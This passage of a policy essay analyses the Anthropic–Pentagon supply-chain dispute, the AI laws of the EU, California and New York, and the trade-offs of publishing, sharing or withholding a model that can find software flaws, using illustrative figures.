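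Anthropic's "veto" was also weaker than the word suggests. The district court found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever.

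The two courts reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation. The majority reasoned that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk (reported in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

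On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

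Both sides rely on the power account, but they disagree about whose power lacks a check. Elections are a real check on the Pentagon, but a poor one on surveillance it keeps secret from voters. Anthropic answers to customers, investors and courts, none of whom represent the people its models might be used against. If Congress wrote the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, neither a company nor a defence secretary would have to set them.

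The dispute also shows a drawback of having several suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Competition stops a government from depending on one company, but it also lets the government choose the most compliant one. If five suppliers each independently had an even chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 3 per cent, whereas a legal ban would bind them all.

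### What the laws assume

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Which models or developers | Harm it is meant to prevent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties normally start above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
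| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | Close to California's (legislators first chose 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion) | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

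The definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53 comes largely from the knowledge account. The harm must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, which is consistent with a concern about uplift. It also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so SB 53 does not address the uses of AI at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

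California's definition also excludes gradual harm, because it covers only harm from "one incident". Leaded petrol and tobacco killed millions of people without any single disaster. An AI product that slowly damaged its users' health could do the same without meeting the definition.

Most of the remedies in California's SB 53 address the problem of developers having information that others lack. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. California also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job involves safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed something wrong might get less protection. OpenAI would probably not have to report a breach like the one at Medicare, which injured nobody. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which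 is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

One part of SB 53 fits the power account better. California set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which could give universities and smaller developers some of the resources that large companies have. A cluster that could compete with theirs would still need substantial funding.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider. It covers fundamental rights and "society as a whole", so a regulator could include the concentration of power. The voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply focuses on four other dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. The AI Act also restrains governments directly, for instance by banning social scoring. But it does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a state's power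 is greatest and hardest to check.

All three laws use computing power to decide which models need the most scrutiny. This is a sensible way to find the richest developers but an unreliable way to find dangerous know-how, because developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a hypothetical rate, then in less than three and a half years developers could match a model that only just met California's threshold while staying below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

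### One model, three choices

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find and exploit 1,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals, banks and power companies use. The developer can publish the weights, give the model to selected defenders or keep it to itself. Suppose too that attackers will get an equally good model elsewhere in seven months. The figures are invented.

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws the model finds. If there are 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 20 per cent of the remaining ones each month, about 210 will be left after seven months. If they fix only 4 per cent over the whole seven months, 960 will be left.

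| Choice | Flaws open to attackers at once | After seven months, with fast repairs | After seven months, if defenders fix only 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 1,000 | 210 | 960 |
| Give it to selected defenders | 0 | 210 | 960 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Publishing a model's weights is the worst choice under the knowledge account, because attackers get the model before anyone has repaired any flaws. The NCSC has already seen attackers use cheap downloadable models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so they cannot reverse the decision. The table may slightly overstate the case against publishing, since more defenders would have the model and might repair flaws faster.

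The power account gives more support to publishing models, because nobody would need permission from a company or a government to use them. But people don't all gain equal power from a model that everyone can download. Vincent and colleagues note that the best closed models may stay ahead, and that people need capital to profit from open ones. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese developers give away models to sell the services around them, which leaves users dependent on those developers.

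A government might not be able to prevent the publication of model weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models in the United States. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections in case they do.

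Withholding the model makes sense under the knowledge account only if nobody else will soon build something similar. Otherwise it wastes the seven months. It is the most worrying choice under the power account, because the developer still has the model. The developer's executives, or a government that put pressure on them, could break into almost any organisation with a tool that nobody outside had seen. Withholding would be safer if outside inspectors could check how the developer used the model, or if the developer deleted it.

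Giving the model to selected defenders does best in the table, but only slightly better than withholding it when repairs are slow. The developer could weaken the objection about power by publishing its selection criteria, giving access to defenders from other countries and small public services, and setting a date after which an outside body decides who gets access. But each new partner adds people who might leak or misuse the model.

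The answer might be different for a model that could help design a pathogen. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a billion people that quickly. A short head start would therefore help much less, which would strengthen the case for limiting the dangerous abilities to a few researchers and for having outsiders watch those researchers.

### Measures that help under either account

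Stronger defences work without anyone having to decide in advance who is dangerous. A hospital that repairs its software quickly is harder for a criminal, a foreign spy agency or a malfunctioning AI agent to attack. Encryption that protects a bank's customers also protects a dissident's messages. Better detection of new diseases would save lives whether an outbreak came from a terrorist, a state laboratory or nature.

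Defences help least when the attacker is the government that runs them. Police who can protect a network can also spy on it, and officials can order a company to weaken its encryption. The money and skilled people needed for repairs are also scarce, and AI that finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them may make the shortage worse. Subsidies for the maintainers of widely used software would address that shortage without giving the maintainers much power over anyone.

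Keeping model weights secure also helps under both accounts, because it stops terrorists from stealing a model and a faction in an army or company from secretly copying one. But the people who secure the weights answer to the company's leaders, so they offer no protection if the leaders are the danger.

Liability deters corporate carelessness whether the harm comes from what a user learned or what an executive ordered. It is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $50 million. A developer that considered only its own losses would spend at most a twentieth of what the risk justified on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap and give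 insurers a reason to inspect the developer, though few would cover a trillion dollars.

Victims also have to prove who harmed them, which is hard if the attacker used a downloaded model and harder if the government is responsible and keeps the evidence secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government wiretapping because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to.
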